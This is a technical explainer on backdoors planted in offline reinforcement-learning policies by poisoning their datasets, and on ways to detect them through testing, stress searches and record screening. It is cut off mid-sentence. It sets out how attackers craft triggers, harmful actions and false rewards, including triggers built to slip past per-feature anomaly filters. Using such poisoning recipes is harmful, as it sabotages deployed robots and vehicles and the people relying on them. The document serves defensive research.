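# Detecting and removing backdoors in offline-trained policies, and why some survive

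## What a backdoor in an offline-trained policy is

A policy is a function that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the function to collect as much reward as it can. A backdoor is behaviour that someone implants in the policy during training and that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The policy works normally until it encounters the trigger, then fails as the attacker intended, for example by steering a car out of its lane or making a walking robot fall over. Policies trained offline, from a fixed recording of past experience, are vulnerable to backdoors because the developer often gets the recording from somebody else.

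### Learning to run from a recording

For example, researchers use a simulated robot called Half-Cheetah as a standard test. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page describes a two-dimensional body with nine links and eight joints, which has to run to the right as fast as possible. At each step, the policy receives the state, s, as 17 numbers for the positions, angles and velocities of the body's parts. It outputs an action, a, consisting of six torques. The simulator then computes the next state, s′, and a reward, r, which is positive for moving forward and negative for moving backward.

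A transition is one recorded step (s, a, r, s′). An episode's transitions in order form a trajectory, and the sum of their rewards is the return. An episode of Half-Cheetah lasts 1,000 steps.

In online reinforcement learning, the policy controls the robot during training and is updated based on the reward each action receives. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must learn a good policy entirely from a file of transitions that some other policy produced. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) published a suite of such files in *D4RL*, and all the attacks described here poison files from that suite. For the "medium" Half-Cheetah file, they trained a policy online, stopped before it had learned to run well, and recorded one million transitions from it.

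The simplest way to train a policy from the file is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. It ignores the rewards and fits a function that reproduces the recorded action in each recorded state. Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to outperform the recorded behaviour. They estimate the return from each action in each state and train the policy to favour the actions with the highest estimates. Those estimates are badly wrong for actions that the file does not contain, so a conservative offline algorithm keeps the policy close to actions that the data supports. Three such algorithms recur in this literature. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its estimates for unsupported actions, BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) picks only among actions that resemble recorded ones, and IQL (implicit Q-learning) never evaluates unrecorded actions.

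### The attacker, the developer and the trigger

Gong, Yang and colleagues described the first backdoor attack on offline reinforcement learning datasets in *BAFFLE* (2022). The final version appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Their attacker is anyone who can alter a dataset that others download, such as the person who collected or maintains it. The attacker needs no simulator and never touches the training code or the finished policy.

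The developer, acting in good faith, downloads the file, trains a policy, checks that it performs well in ordinary conditions and deploys it. The attacker presents the trigger only after deployment, for instance by putting a small sign beside a road.

An attacker could plausibly poison the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *UBA-ORL* that recommendation and mobility systems already train on logs pooled from many parties, any of whom could contribute bad records. It is less plausible that the attacker could then present the trigger to the deployed policy. In Half-Cheetah, the trigger consists of particular values in some of the velocity readings, and on a real machine somebody would have to get those values into the sensors. Wang and colleagues list some ways to do this, including spoofed GPS signals and printed markers in a camera's view, but they concede that redundant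 sensors and anomaly detectors make such attacks harder. An in-distribution trigger, which consists of values or objects that occur naturally but rarely, reduces this difficulty because it may appear without any tampering.

A trigger can also be an event, such as a particular action by an opponent in a game. *PolicyGuard* (2026) covers both this kind of trigger and patterns inside the state. It formally defines a backdoored policy as one that behaves as a losing policy if the trigger is present and as a winning policy otherwise.

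### What a poisoned record contains

In Gong and colleagues' attack, the attacker alters a fraction of the dataset's transitions, called the poisoning rate. In each one, the attacker adds the trigger, δ, to the state, replaces the recorded action with a harmful one, and sets the reward to a high value. The harmful action comes from a weak policy, one that earns as little return as possible.

The aim has two parts. Let N be a normal policy, W the weak policy and π the policy that the developer will end up with. The attacker wants π to minimise

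Σ Dist[π(s), N(s)] + Σ Dist[π(s+δ), W(s)]

where both sums run over states and Dist measures how far apart two policies' choices of action are. The first term is small if π acts normally in ordinary states. The second is small if π, on seeing the trigger, does what the weak policy would have done in the same state. The attacker cannot carry out this minimisation, having no access to π. All they can do is edit the file and hope that an algorithm they did not choose will do the rest.

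It usually does, and the reason lies in how the algorithm estimates value. In the standard scheme the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

averaged over the possible next states s′ and the policy's next actions a′, with γ a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. For a triggered state, nearly all the evidence in the file concerns the harmful action, and that evidence is a high r. The second term can mislead as well. In the poisoned transitions that Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, write out, the next state stays as recorded, so the harmful action also takes credit for progress that the original, sensible action made. An algorithm that prefers high estimates will therefore choose the harmful action whenever it sees the trigger. The unaltered records, still the large majority, keep its behaviour in ordinary states roughly where it should be.

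An online learner could try the harmful action, observe the robot stumble and revise its estimate of the action's value. An offline learner never tries any actions, so it treats the poisoned record like any other.

Conservatism offers limited protection because it keeps the policy close to the data, which now contains the harmful action. Zhao and colleagues argue that it still weakens crude attacks, whose actions or triggers lie far from the rest of the dataset. Behaviour cloning can learn the backdoor without the false reward because it copies the actions in the data, including the harmful action in triggered states.

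### How much damage the attack did

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated tasks: Half-Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, and Carla-Lane, in which a car has to keep its lane using a small camera image. For each task, they replaced 10% of the transitions and trained policies with behaviour cloning and eight offline reinforcement learning algorithms, including CQL, BCQ and IQL. They ran every policy for 100 test episodes. The poisoning reduced the clean return, which is the average return without the trigger, by only 3.4% on average.

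They then presented the trigger either for several steps in a row or for single steps at regular intervals. The table gives the average fall in return for each task when the trigger covered about 20 steps of the episode.

| Task | Transitions in the file | 20 steps in a row | About 20 single steps, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,000,000 | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,000,000 | 53.9% | 12.9% |
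| Walker2D | 1,000,000 | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 100,000 | 47.4% | 20.1% |

In the robot tasks, 20 steps are 2% of a full episode. A policy can apparently recover from one bad action far more easily than from 20 in a row.

Gong and colleagues rescale each return so that the weakest policy on the task scores 0 and the best policy from clean data scores 1, then compute the relative fall. On Half-Cheetah, those scores correspond to returns of −374 and 4,706. The CQL policy went from 4,700 to 1,710, a fall of 63.6% in raw return and 58.9% on the rescaled measure. Each figure in the table averages nine such falls, and some of the nine policies barely worked even without a trigger. On Carla-Lane, five of them earned less than 50 without one, against 440 for the best clean policy. The three that drove well, trained by behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL, lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%. The average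 of 47.4% therefore overstates the trigger's effect on a competent driving policy.

Every algorithm tested produced policies that were vulnerable to the backdoor. Averaged over the four tasks, the 20-step trigger reduced performance by 49.5% for CQL policies, 53.0% for IQL and 56.5% for BCQ, somewhat less than the 59.9% for behaviour cloning. An offline version of soft actor-critic had the smallest drop, 44.0%, but this is not evidence of resistance because the algorithm had failed to learn Half-Cheetah or Hopper.

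A trigger can lower a policy's return even without a backdoor, because odd sensor readings can confuse any policy. To measure this effect, Gong and colleagues showed the trigger to policies trained on clean data, whose return fell by 3.3% on average. The return of poisoned policies fell by 27.4% under the same conditions, so most of the drop comes from what they learned from the poisoned records.

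However, the control used a trigger that appeared for only one step in every 20. The paper gives no such comparison for a trigger that lasts 20 steps in a row, the setting behind its main results. A clean Hopper that receives false velocities for 20 consecutive steps might well fall over too.

### Whether the result holds up elsewhere

Two later papers re-ran the attack as a baseline for their own attacks, and both found it weaker than originally reported. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the medium Half-Cheetah data and showed the trigger for 20 consecutive steps. The table compares their returns with the original ones.

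| Algorithm | Gong and colleagues: without trigger, with trigger | Zhao and colleagues: without trigger, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 4,700, then 1,710 | 4,695, then 4,576 |
| IQL | 4,451, then 1,586 | 4,641, then 4,527 |
| BCQ | 4,635, then 2,025 | 4,591, then 4,484 |

The two results differ greatly. A policy that earns 4,700 over 1,000 steps earns about 94 in 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues' CQL policy lost 119, roughly the reward for the triggered steps, so the robot must have kept running afterward. The original policy lost nearly 3,000, so it cannot have recovered. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they had no incentive to make a rival's attack look strong.

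When the trigger appears at every tenth step, the two papers' results are much closer. The CQL policy's return fell to 3,048 in the original experiments and to 2,944 in the later ones, so a backdoor was present in both. Returns for IQL and BCQ again fell less in the later experiments, but still substantially.

Wang and colleagues used a different trigger, shown for up to 10 steps in a row, on Hopper and Walker2D with three offline algorithms. Return fell by 16.0% on average. In the original results for the same six combinations, also with 10 triggered steps, the average fall was about 44% when computed the same way. For IQL on Hopper, return did not fall at all, compared with a fall of 80% in the original results. Because the trigger differs, this is not a strict replication.

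Three groups have now observed that poisoned offline data can implant a backdoor. The backdoor's strength seems to depend heavily on the trigger, the algorithm and details of the set-up that nobody has identified. A defence that appears to halve the damage in one paper may therefore have been tested against a much weaker attack than a defence in another. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

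### Where a defender can act

A developer can first look for a backdoor in the dataset, by checking where the file came from and screening its records for signs of tampering. Screening requires access to the records and, for some methods, a smaller set of clean data to compare them with. Gong and colleagues also recommend that dataset owners publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the download is what the owner released, but it doesn't help if the attacker is the owner or someone who contributed to the file before its release.

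During training, the developer can choose a method that limits how much any small group of records can influence the policy. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like but must control the training run, so someone who receives a finished policy can't use this method.

Once the policy is trained, a developer can test it, search for the trigger, remove suspicious parts of the network, or train it further. Altering or retraining the network requires access to its weights, and clean fine-tuning also requires data the developer has good reason to trust. Gong and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning and three existing detection methods and got poor results overall.

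Measuring whether any of this has worked requires a simulator or trials on the real system, but people often turn to offline learning because trials are expensive or dangerous. Fu and colleagues supplied simulators with their datasets because they judged that estimating a policy's return from recorded data alone was not yet reliable enough.

A test result can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues built a backdoor that stays mostly dormant until the developer deletes certain records at a contributor's request and retrains the policy. The trigger reduced the policies' return by an average of 10.1% before the deletion and 33.5% after it, so a developer who removes data has to test the retrained policy again.

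The last opportunity to defend against a backdoor comes at deployment, when a monitor can watch the policy as it runs and intervene before an action takes effect. *PolicyGuard* does this at each step. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines the distribution of the policy's actions, which it reports is shifted in backdoored policies even when no trigger is present. With this kind of monitor, the developer doesn't have to retrain the policy, but the monitor must be fast, and the machine needs a safe alternative when the monitor rejects an action.

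## Why a good average return does not show that a policy is clean

Developers usually run a newly trained policy for some test episodes and deploy it if its average return is high enough. This acceptance test catches a policy that often falls over or leaves its lane. But a backdoored policy earns its ordinary return in every episode without the trigger, so the average can reveal the backdoor only if some test episodes happen to contain the trigger.

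### How often a test meets the trigger

Suppose that a fraction p of test episodes contains the trigger. Let C be the clean return and T the triggered return, which is the average return of episodes with the trigger. The expected result of the test is

(1 − p) · C + p · T = C − p · (C − T)

so the backdoor lowers the average by p times the damage it does. Each episode misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and the chance that n independent episodes include it at least once is

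1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

Gong and colleagues trained a CQL policy on poisoned Half-Cheetah data. Its return was 4,700 without the trigger and 1,710 when the trigger lasted 20 steps, a difference of 2,990. The table applies the formulas to this policy.

| Share of episodes with the trigger | Fall in expected average | Chance that 100 episodes include the trigger | Episodes for a 95% chance |
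|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29.9 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.01% | about 3 million |
| none | 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

Gong and colleagues averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes, following common practice in offline reinforcement learning. If the trigger arose by chance in one episode in 10,000, 100 episodes would not include it 99% of the time.

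A backdoored policy may pass a test even when the trigger appears during it. If the trigger appears in one of 100 episodes, the average return falls by 0.6%, to about 4,670. Suppose the developer accepts any policy that earns at least 90% of 4,706, the return of the best policy trained on clean data. The backdoored policy would fail only if the trigger appeared in at least 16 of the 100 episodes. The CQL policy from the re-run by Zhao and colleagues, which lost only 119 points when a 20-step trigger was present, would pass even if that trigger appeared in every episode.

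The last row of the table describes Gong and colleagues' scenario, in which the trigger appears only after deployment. During the test p is zero, so the expected average is exactly C, and running more episodes would only measure C more precisely. After deployment, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears, and the test gives no information about that choice. An in-distribution trigger can appear in a test by accident, but the attacker can pick one that rarely does.

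Penalizing failures more heavily doesn't help if the test contains none. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that crashes even slightly more often than that is worse than no car at all. But a test drive of a few thousand miles will almost certainly contain no crash, so the car will get a perfect score however large the penalty is.

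They conclude that random testing needs at least 1/ε episodes to show that a failure rate is below ε. Even then, a policy that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε episodes without failing. Their appendix mistakenly puts the chance of seeing no failure after 2/ε episodes above 50%, but the formula given there yields about 13.5%.

### Whether poisoning lowers the clean return

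A developer might still notice a poisoned dataset if it made the policy worse at its ordinary task. Gong and colleagues measured this drop in performance by comparing the policies each algorithm produced when trained on clean and poisoned data. For each task, the table shows the average drop beside the spread of clean returns among the nine poisoned policies, one from each algorithm.

| Task | Average cost of 10% poisoning | Lowest clean return | Median | Highest |
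|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 496 | 3,331 | 3,578 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | −300 | 4,201 | 4,700 |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 756 | 2,667 | 3,507 |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | −34 | 49 | 420 |

The choice of algorithm affects returns far more than the poison does. Even excluding the algorithm that failed to learn Half-Cheetah, clean returns on that task ranged from 4,100 to 4,700, a gap of 13%. The poison lowered returns there by 0.3%. The average drop on Hopper was 9.6%, but about four of those percentage points come from a single algorithm, BEAR, which lost roughly 35%. Gong and colleagues note that earlier researchers also found BEAR's results on Hopper unusually variable, so the poison may not explain the whole loss.

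A developer can't measure this loss directly, because that requires a clean copy of the dataset. They can only compare the policy with published returns or their own earlier runs, which also vary. Gong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both applied the same attack to 10% of the medium Walker2D file. Their CQL policies had similar clean returns, 3,507 and 3,402. But their BCQ policies earned 2,883 and 2,052, a difference of 29%, and their IQL policies earned 1,629 and 1,227, a difference of 25%. These gaps combine the effect of the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, with that of any differences in implementation, and neither group's table separates the two. A developer could easily attribute a 3% loss to chance.

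In one case, the poison lowered the return enough for an acceptance test to catch it. Zhao and colleagues applied Gong and colleagues' attack to the medium Hopper dataset, and a policy trained on it with CQL had a clean return of 951, against about 2,000 for a policy trained on clean data. Gong and colleagues' original experiments used a different Hopper dataset that also contained expert behaviour, and a CQL policy trained on the poisoned version had a return of 3,075. Whether the average return reveals the attack can therefore depend on the dataset.

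The developer would still need to know what return to expect. An IQL policy from the same poisoned file earned 1,006, so someone who tried only CQL and IQL might conclude that the recordings were poor. A BCQ policy earned 2,157, which would make that explanation less likely. Training several algorithms on the same file is an easy way to spot this kind of damage, though it can't show that a dataset is clean.

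Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the trigger, which consisted of typical sensor values that the policy could confuse with ordinary states. Their own experiments suggest other causes as well. Their attack altered half as many records and left CQL with a clean return of 1,941. Any one of three changes roughly halved that return. Switching to the older trigger lowered it to 978, switching to the older harmful actions to 997, and doubling the number of altered records to 937. An acceptance test therefore gives attackers some reason to be careful, but it would not have stopped this attack, because a policy with a return of 1,941 would have looked normal.

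### Estimating the return from the dataset

A developer who can't run the policy may turn to off-policy evaluation, which estimates its return from recorded data. An estimate from a poisoned dataset has the added problem of relying on evidence supplied by the attacker.

One approach fits a value function, Q(s, a), to the records, as most offline algorithms do in training, and uses it to estimate the value of the actions the policy would choose. The false rewards that taught the policy the harmful action also raise that action's estimated value, so the estimate for a triggered state can be high even when the robot would fall over.

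Another approach gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If trajectory i has return g_i, the estimate is

Σ ρ_i · g_i / Σ ρ_i

where the weight ρ_i multiplies together, over all steps of the trajectory, the ratio

(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the recorded behaviour takes it)

The developer often has to estimate the denominator from the same file. In triggered states, almost every action in the file is the harmful one. A backdoored policy would choose that action too, so the ratio is near one and the false reward counts in full. A clean policy would almost never choose it, so the ratio is near zero, and a single such step removes almost all of the trajectory's weight. If an attacker has altered 10% of transitions at random, practically every 1,000-step trajectory contains an altered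 step. The estimator would then discard most of the evidence about a clean policy and keep the evidence that favours a backdoored one. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. Weights that multiply so many ratios are unreliable even on clean data.

A related attack can make these estimates badly wrong by changing a small part of the data. Lobo, Singh and colleagues tested five estimators in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024), using datasets from three control tasks and two medical ones, cancer and HIV treatment. They calculated how strongly each record influenced the estimate and made small changes to the most influential records. Altering 3–5% of the observed states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best HIV treatment policy. The error exceeded 100% in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak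 engine has to get up a hill. The weighted average above was among the more robust estimators, while fitting a value function directly was among the least robust.

These results are about evaluating a fixed policy and involve no backdoor. The attacker also knew the policy, the data and the estimation method, whereas Gong and colleagues' attacker knows only the data. The experiment therefore shows how large the errors can get when an attacker tries to cause them, not how large they would be on a dataset poisoned only to implant a backdoor.

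Evaluating the policy on a separate, trusted dataset avoids the false rewards. But a trusted dataset doesn't contain the attacker's trigger either, so p is zero again.

### Searching for failures

A better test is to search for situations in which the policy fails instead of waiting for them to occur. To do this, the developer needs a simulator or a controlled trial in which they can choose the conditions.

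Uesato and colleagues did this for policies trained by online reinforcement learning. Some drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Others kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if it fell. The researchers trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, meaning the track's shape or the humanoid's initial pose. The finished policies failed too rarely to provide enough examples. The median humanoid policy, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, failed once in 110,000 episodes. So the researchers trained the predictor on failures by earlier, weaker versions of the policy during training.

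Each search drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. The median driving policy failed after 5 episodes on average, against 1,000 for random testing. The figures for the humanoid were 33 and 110,000. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours.

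The saving depends on weaker versions of the policy failing in similar ways to the finished one. That is plausible for a humanoid that has always struggled with certain poses. But a policy learns a backdoor during training, so an early version may not have it yet, and its failures would then direct the search elsewhere. Offline training also produces no record of earlier versions failing, because none of them ever ran. The developer would have to collect those failures separately in a simulator.

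The search also covered only starting conditions from the range used in the ordinary test. It could find a trigger that consisted of an unusual pose or track, but not one that consisted of false sensor readings appearing halfway through an episode, because the researchers never varied the readings.

In adaptive stress testing, the tester trains a second policy by reinforcement learning to disturb what the system observes, rewarding it for causing a failure and for using disturbances that are likely to occur. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a commercial truck's planning software in simulation. The planner chooses paths by rules and numerical optimisation, so the test is evidence about the search method, not about learned policies. In the test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck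 while the search added errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceived it.

Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. After 1,000 episodes of training, the stress tester caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further episodes. Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, a generative network that they repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused collisions in only about 3% of its 300 evaluation episodes, but these collisions were more varied and involved more likely errors. The stress tester tended to find one pattern and keep using it. This could be a serious weakness when looking for a backdoor, because a search that has found an ordinary flaw may keep exploiting it and never reach the trigger.

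The type of disturbance also limits what the search can find. A search that only varies errors in another vehicle's position will never produce a small sign beside the road. The reward for likely disturbances makes sense for sensor noise, but it steers the search away from improbable patterns, which an attacker has good reason to choose. A developer looking for a backdoor would have to weaken or remove that reward and allow every kind of input an attacker could plausibly control, which makes the search much larger.

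Stress testing also benefits from near misses. Warner and colleagues gave their tester a smaller penalty when the truck came closer to the other vehicle, so the tester could improve before it caused any collisions. However, a backdoored policy may behave normally when it sees half of a trigger, in which case the search gets no sign that it is close.

More encouragingly, Gong and colleagues found that adding small random noise to their triggers reduced the average loss of return only slightly, from 31.0% to 30.4%. A search for a trigger may therefore succeed without reproducing it exactly, though nobody knows how close it would have to get.

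A developer could also test the right pattern and fail to recognise it because it was shown too briefly. In Gong and colleagues' Half-Cheetah experiment, showing the trigger to a CQL policy for five consecutive steps lowered its return by only 271 points, while showing it for 20 steps lowered the return by 2,990. The developer therefore has to vary both the pattern and how long it is shown.

Some of the failures that a search finds will be unrelated to a backdoor. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine collisions that the diffusion model produced to be physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes. A developer who has a policy from a trusted source can check for this by applying the same disturbance to it. If both policies fail, the disturbance may be too severe. If only the suspect policy fails, the developer has a reason to investigate, although the two may also differ in ordinary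 robustness.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to backdoors, looking for input sequences that minimise the policy's return.

### Estimating the failure rate

Searching can show that a failure exists, but not how often it would occur in normal use. Importance sampling provides that estimate. The tester draws conditions x from a distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of a condition in normal use, the estimated failure rate over n tests is

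(1/n) · Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · c(x)

where c(x) is 1 if the policy failed and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a policy always fails on one group of conditions, which normally makes up one case in 10,000. The tester changes the sampling so that the group makes up one case in ten. The group is now sampled 1,000 times as often, so each failure counts as 1/1,000. In 1,000 tests, the tester sees about 100 failures, which add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives the correct failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With the normal sampling, 1,000 tests would most likely have found no failures.

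Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose q. This cut the number of episodes needed from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. In each case, the target was an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

The estimate is reliable only if q covers all the ways the policy can fail. If q almost never produces some type of failure, most test runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low. When one does appear, its weight p(x)/q(x) is so large that it dominates the result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem, called under-coverage, in language models and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the altered sampling produces many more failures than before. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance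 sampling with adaptive exploration to reach critical conditions that normal sampling rarely produces. A hidden trigger is an extreme case of under-coverage, because the tester does not know where q should put more probability.

Even perfect coverage would not help if only the attacker presents the trigger. The probability p(x) of each triggered condition in normal use would then be zero, so every triggered failure would get zero weight and the estimated failure rate would also be zero. That estimate is correct for accidents, but it does not measure how the policy behaves when somebody presents the trigger deliberately.

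### Reporting the worst case

For deliberate triggers, the lowest return that the tester could produce is more relevant than the average. If one episode in 100 contains the trigger, the Half-Cheetah policy's average return is still about 4,670, but its lowest return is about 1,710, which readers would notice. Publishing the lowest return takes no extra work.

With random episodes, however, the lowest return is informative only if a failure occurs. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy from different points in its training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Testing guided by the failure predictor quickly exposed the weak versions and let them choose a policy more than three times as reliable.

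A worst-case result should come from a search, and the developer should report which inputs the tester could change, by how much, for how many steps, and over how many episodes. A lowest return of 4,400 means little if the search varied only the starting pose.

The formula at the start of this section gives the strongest claim a developer can make from random tests alone. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 episodes without failing. After 100 episodes without a failure, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than about 3% of episodes under the same conditions, but can't claim anything about episodes in which an attacker chooses what the policy sees.

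## Screening the dataset's records before training

Ordinary test episodes rarely contain the trigger, but a poisoned dataset must contain it many times for the policy to learn to respond to it. An attacker who alters 5% of a million transitions leaves 50,000 poisoned examples in the dataset, usually with a harmful action and a false reward. A developer can look for these examples before training.

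The checks in this section need only the records, some knowledge of the task and, in some cases, a smaller set of trusted data. Methods such as activation clustering instead look for poisoned records in the activations of a network already trained on the suspect dataset. Each check in this section scores every record and flags those that score above a threshold. If the developer sets the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of scores on trusted data, the check will flag about one clean record in 1,000.

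### Four signs of an altered record

In the table, R is the task's reward formula and f is a simulator, or a model fitted to trusted data, that predicts the next state.

| Sign | Score | Threshold | Poison it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | Distance of s from typical states | High percentile of scores on trusted data | Triggers made of rare values or rare combinations |
| Reward that does not fit | Size of r − R(s, a, s′) | Small error, or a high percentile on trusted data | False rewards |
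| Next state that does not fit | Size of s′ − f(s, a) | High percentile of f's errors on trusted data | An altered state or action beside the original next state |
| Break between neighbours | Gap between s′ at step t and s at step t + 1 | Rounding error | A state altered in one record but not in the record before it |

The simplest check on states measures how many standard deviations each feature, such as a joint's speed, lies from its mean. A threshold of three standard deviations catches triggers with extreme values. But Gong and colleagues set the three velocity readings in their trigger to the median values in the file, so on those features a triggered record looks more normal than most clean ones. Counting repeated values would work better. In their Half-Cheetah file, the same three numbers would appear together in about 100,000 of the million records, whereas sensor readings with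 many decimal places almost never repeat exactly. The count would fail if the trigger's values varied from record to record.

The false rewards also look normal on their own. Gong and colleagues used the 75th percentile of the rewards in the file, so a quarter of the clean records have higher ones. The developer has to compare each reward with what the robot did. In Half-Cheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques, and the developer can recompute it approximately from the recorded motion and action. The recomputed value will differ from the false reward unless the original reward was close to it. This check is much weaker if people assigned the rewards by hand, and it can't be used on imitation learning data that contains no rewards.

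The check on next states works because an attacker who edits a record afterward can't easily work out what the robot would have done. In the poisoned transitions that Zhao and colleagues describe, the next state still shows the result of the original action. But they choose harmful actions close to the original ones, so the difference after one step may be too small to notice. The altered state is stronger evidence of poisoning, because they deliberately change a feature strongly correlated with others so that the change will "significantly violate the learned environmental dynamics", and this check measures such violations.

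The check that takes the least work compares neighbouring records. If the file stores a next state with every record, that next state should equal the state in the following record of the same trajectory. Zhao and colleagues' attack, as written, changes the state but not the next state stored one record earlier. Comparing the two would therefore expose every altered record except those at the start of an episode, with practically no false alarms. Even if someone has shuffled the file, the developer can search for a state that matches each next state.

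Many dataset files don't store next states separately. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, stores each trajectory once and takes the next state from the following step. Altering a state in such a file also changes the previous step's next state, so the two still match. The alteration still leaves a jump, where a reading leaves its path for one step and then returns. The developer can look for jumps by comparing each state with the average of the states just before and after it, but the threshold has to allow for real jumps, such as when a foot hits the ground.

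Poisoned records that an attacker collected in the real world can pass most of these checks. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes poisoning during data collection from poisoning afterward. If an attacker puts a marker in front of the camera and makes the robot perform the harmful action while recording, the next states and neighbouring records will all be consistent, and only the reward can be false. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies clean-label poisoning in imitation learning, another difficult case, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the observations but leaves the correct actions in place. A developer would have to find the trigger in the images.

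### A trigger that only a joint check can see

Zhao and colleagues claim that their triggers are "statistically in-distribution yet physically distinguishable" and bypass anomaly detection filters. To create a trigger, they set one feature to its 95th percentile and leave correlated features unchanged. A worked example with two features shows how far the claim holds.

Suppose two joint speeds follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, so they almost always rise and fall together. Let x and y be their distances from their means in standard deviations. In a triggered record, the first speed is at its 95th percentile (x = 1.645) and the second is at its mean (y = 0). Each value is ordinary on its own, so a threshold of three standard deviations would pass both.

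The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for correlation. For two features with correlation ρ, it is

D = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)]

which for the triggered record gives

D = √[1.645² / (1 − 0.95²)] = √(2.706 / 0.0975) ≈ 5.3

Only about one in a million clean records would lie this far out. If both speeds were at their 95th percentile, D would be only 1.7. The triggered record stands out because one joint moves at average speed, so its partner's speed should be within about 0.3 standard deviations of average, but it is 1.645 away.

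Checking features one at a time therefore misses the trigger, but checking them together can reveal it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it falls in a low-density region of the joint distribution. This also seems to help the policy recognise it. When the trigger appeared at every tenth step on Walker2D, their CQL policy's return fell to 452, compared with 2,741 for a trigger made of median values. The difference was smaller when the triggers appeared for 20 consecutive steps, and the median-value trigger lowered the return more when they appeared at every twentieth step, so the advantage isn't general.

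Some triggered records would be less obvious than the one in the example, because the trigger fits the rest of the record when the second speed was already high. If the attacker picks records at random and the developer sets the threshold at 3.7, which flags one clean record in 1,000, the check would catch about 70% of the triggered records. In a file of a million records, 5% of them poisoned, that is about 35,000 true detections and 950 false alarms.

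This calculation assumes the developer knows the clean correlation. If they estimate the means and correlation from the poisoned file, the poison lowers the estimated correlation from 0.95 to about 0.87. The distance in the example then falls from 5.3 to 3.0, and the share of triggered records caught falls from 70% to about 36%. The developer should therefore estimate these values from trusted data or use a robust method that leaves out the most extreme records.

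Real data may be harder to screen. Half-Cheetah's state has 17 features, and the relations between them change as the robot moves through its stride, so a single set of correlations describes them poorly. Zhao and colleagues don't report the correlations of the features they altered, and they didn't test their claim with a filter. In their experiments, CQL, IQL and BCQ learned the backdoor while keeping a reasonable clean return. Those algorithms restrict which actions a policy may prefer but don't search the dataset for strange states, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a filter would succeed.

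### Why scores for whole trajectories miss altered steps

Some filters score whole trajectories, often by averaging over the steps, and this can hide an isolated altered transition. In the two-feature example, the average distance of a clean record is about 1.25. Altering one step in a 1,000-step trajectory so that its distance becomes 5.3 raises the trajectory's average by 0.004. The averages of clean trajectories would differ by about 0.02 even if their steps were independent, and by more in practice because neighbouring steps are similar.

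Poisoning more of the dataset doesn't necessarily make this comparison easier. If an attacker alters 5% of transitions at random, every 1,000-step trajectory contains about 50 altered transitions. The averages all rise by similar amounts, so no trajectory looks unusual. The developer could see the rise only by comparing the file with clean trajectories.

Scoring each trajectory by its most unusual step avoids the problem. In the example, a clean trajectory has at most a 0.1% chance of containing a step as far out as 5.3. A trajectory score is more useful when the poison fills whole episodes, as it did when Bühler and Schutera (2026) attacked a real robot arm in *!Imperio, smolVLA*. They trained a model by imitation learning to pick up a toy brick, given camera images and a written instruction. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contained a trigger word, the camera image never changed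 and every recorded action was the same.

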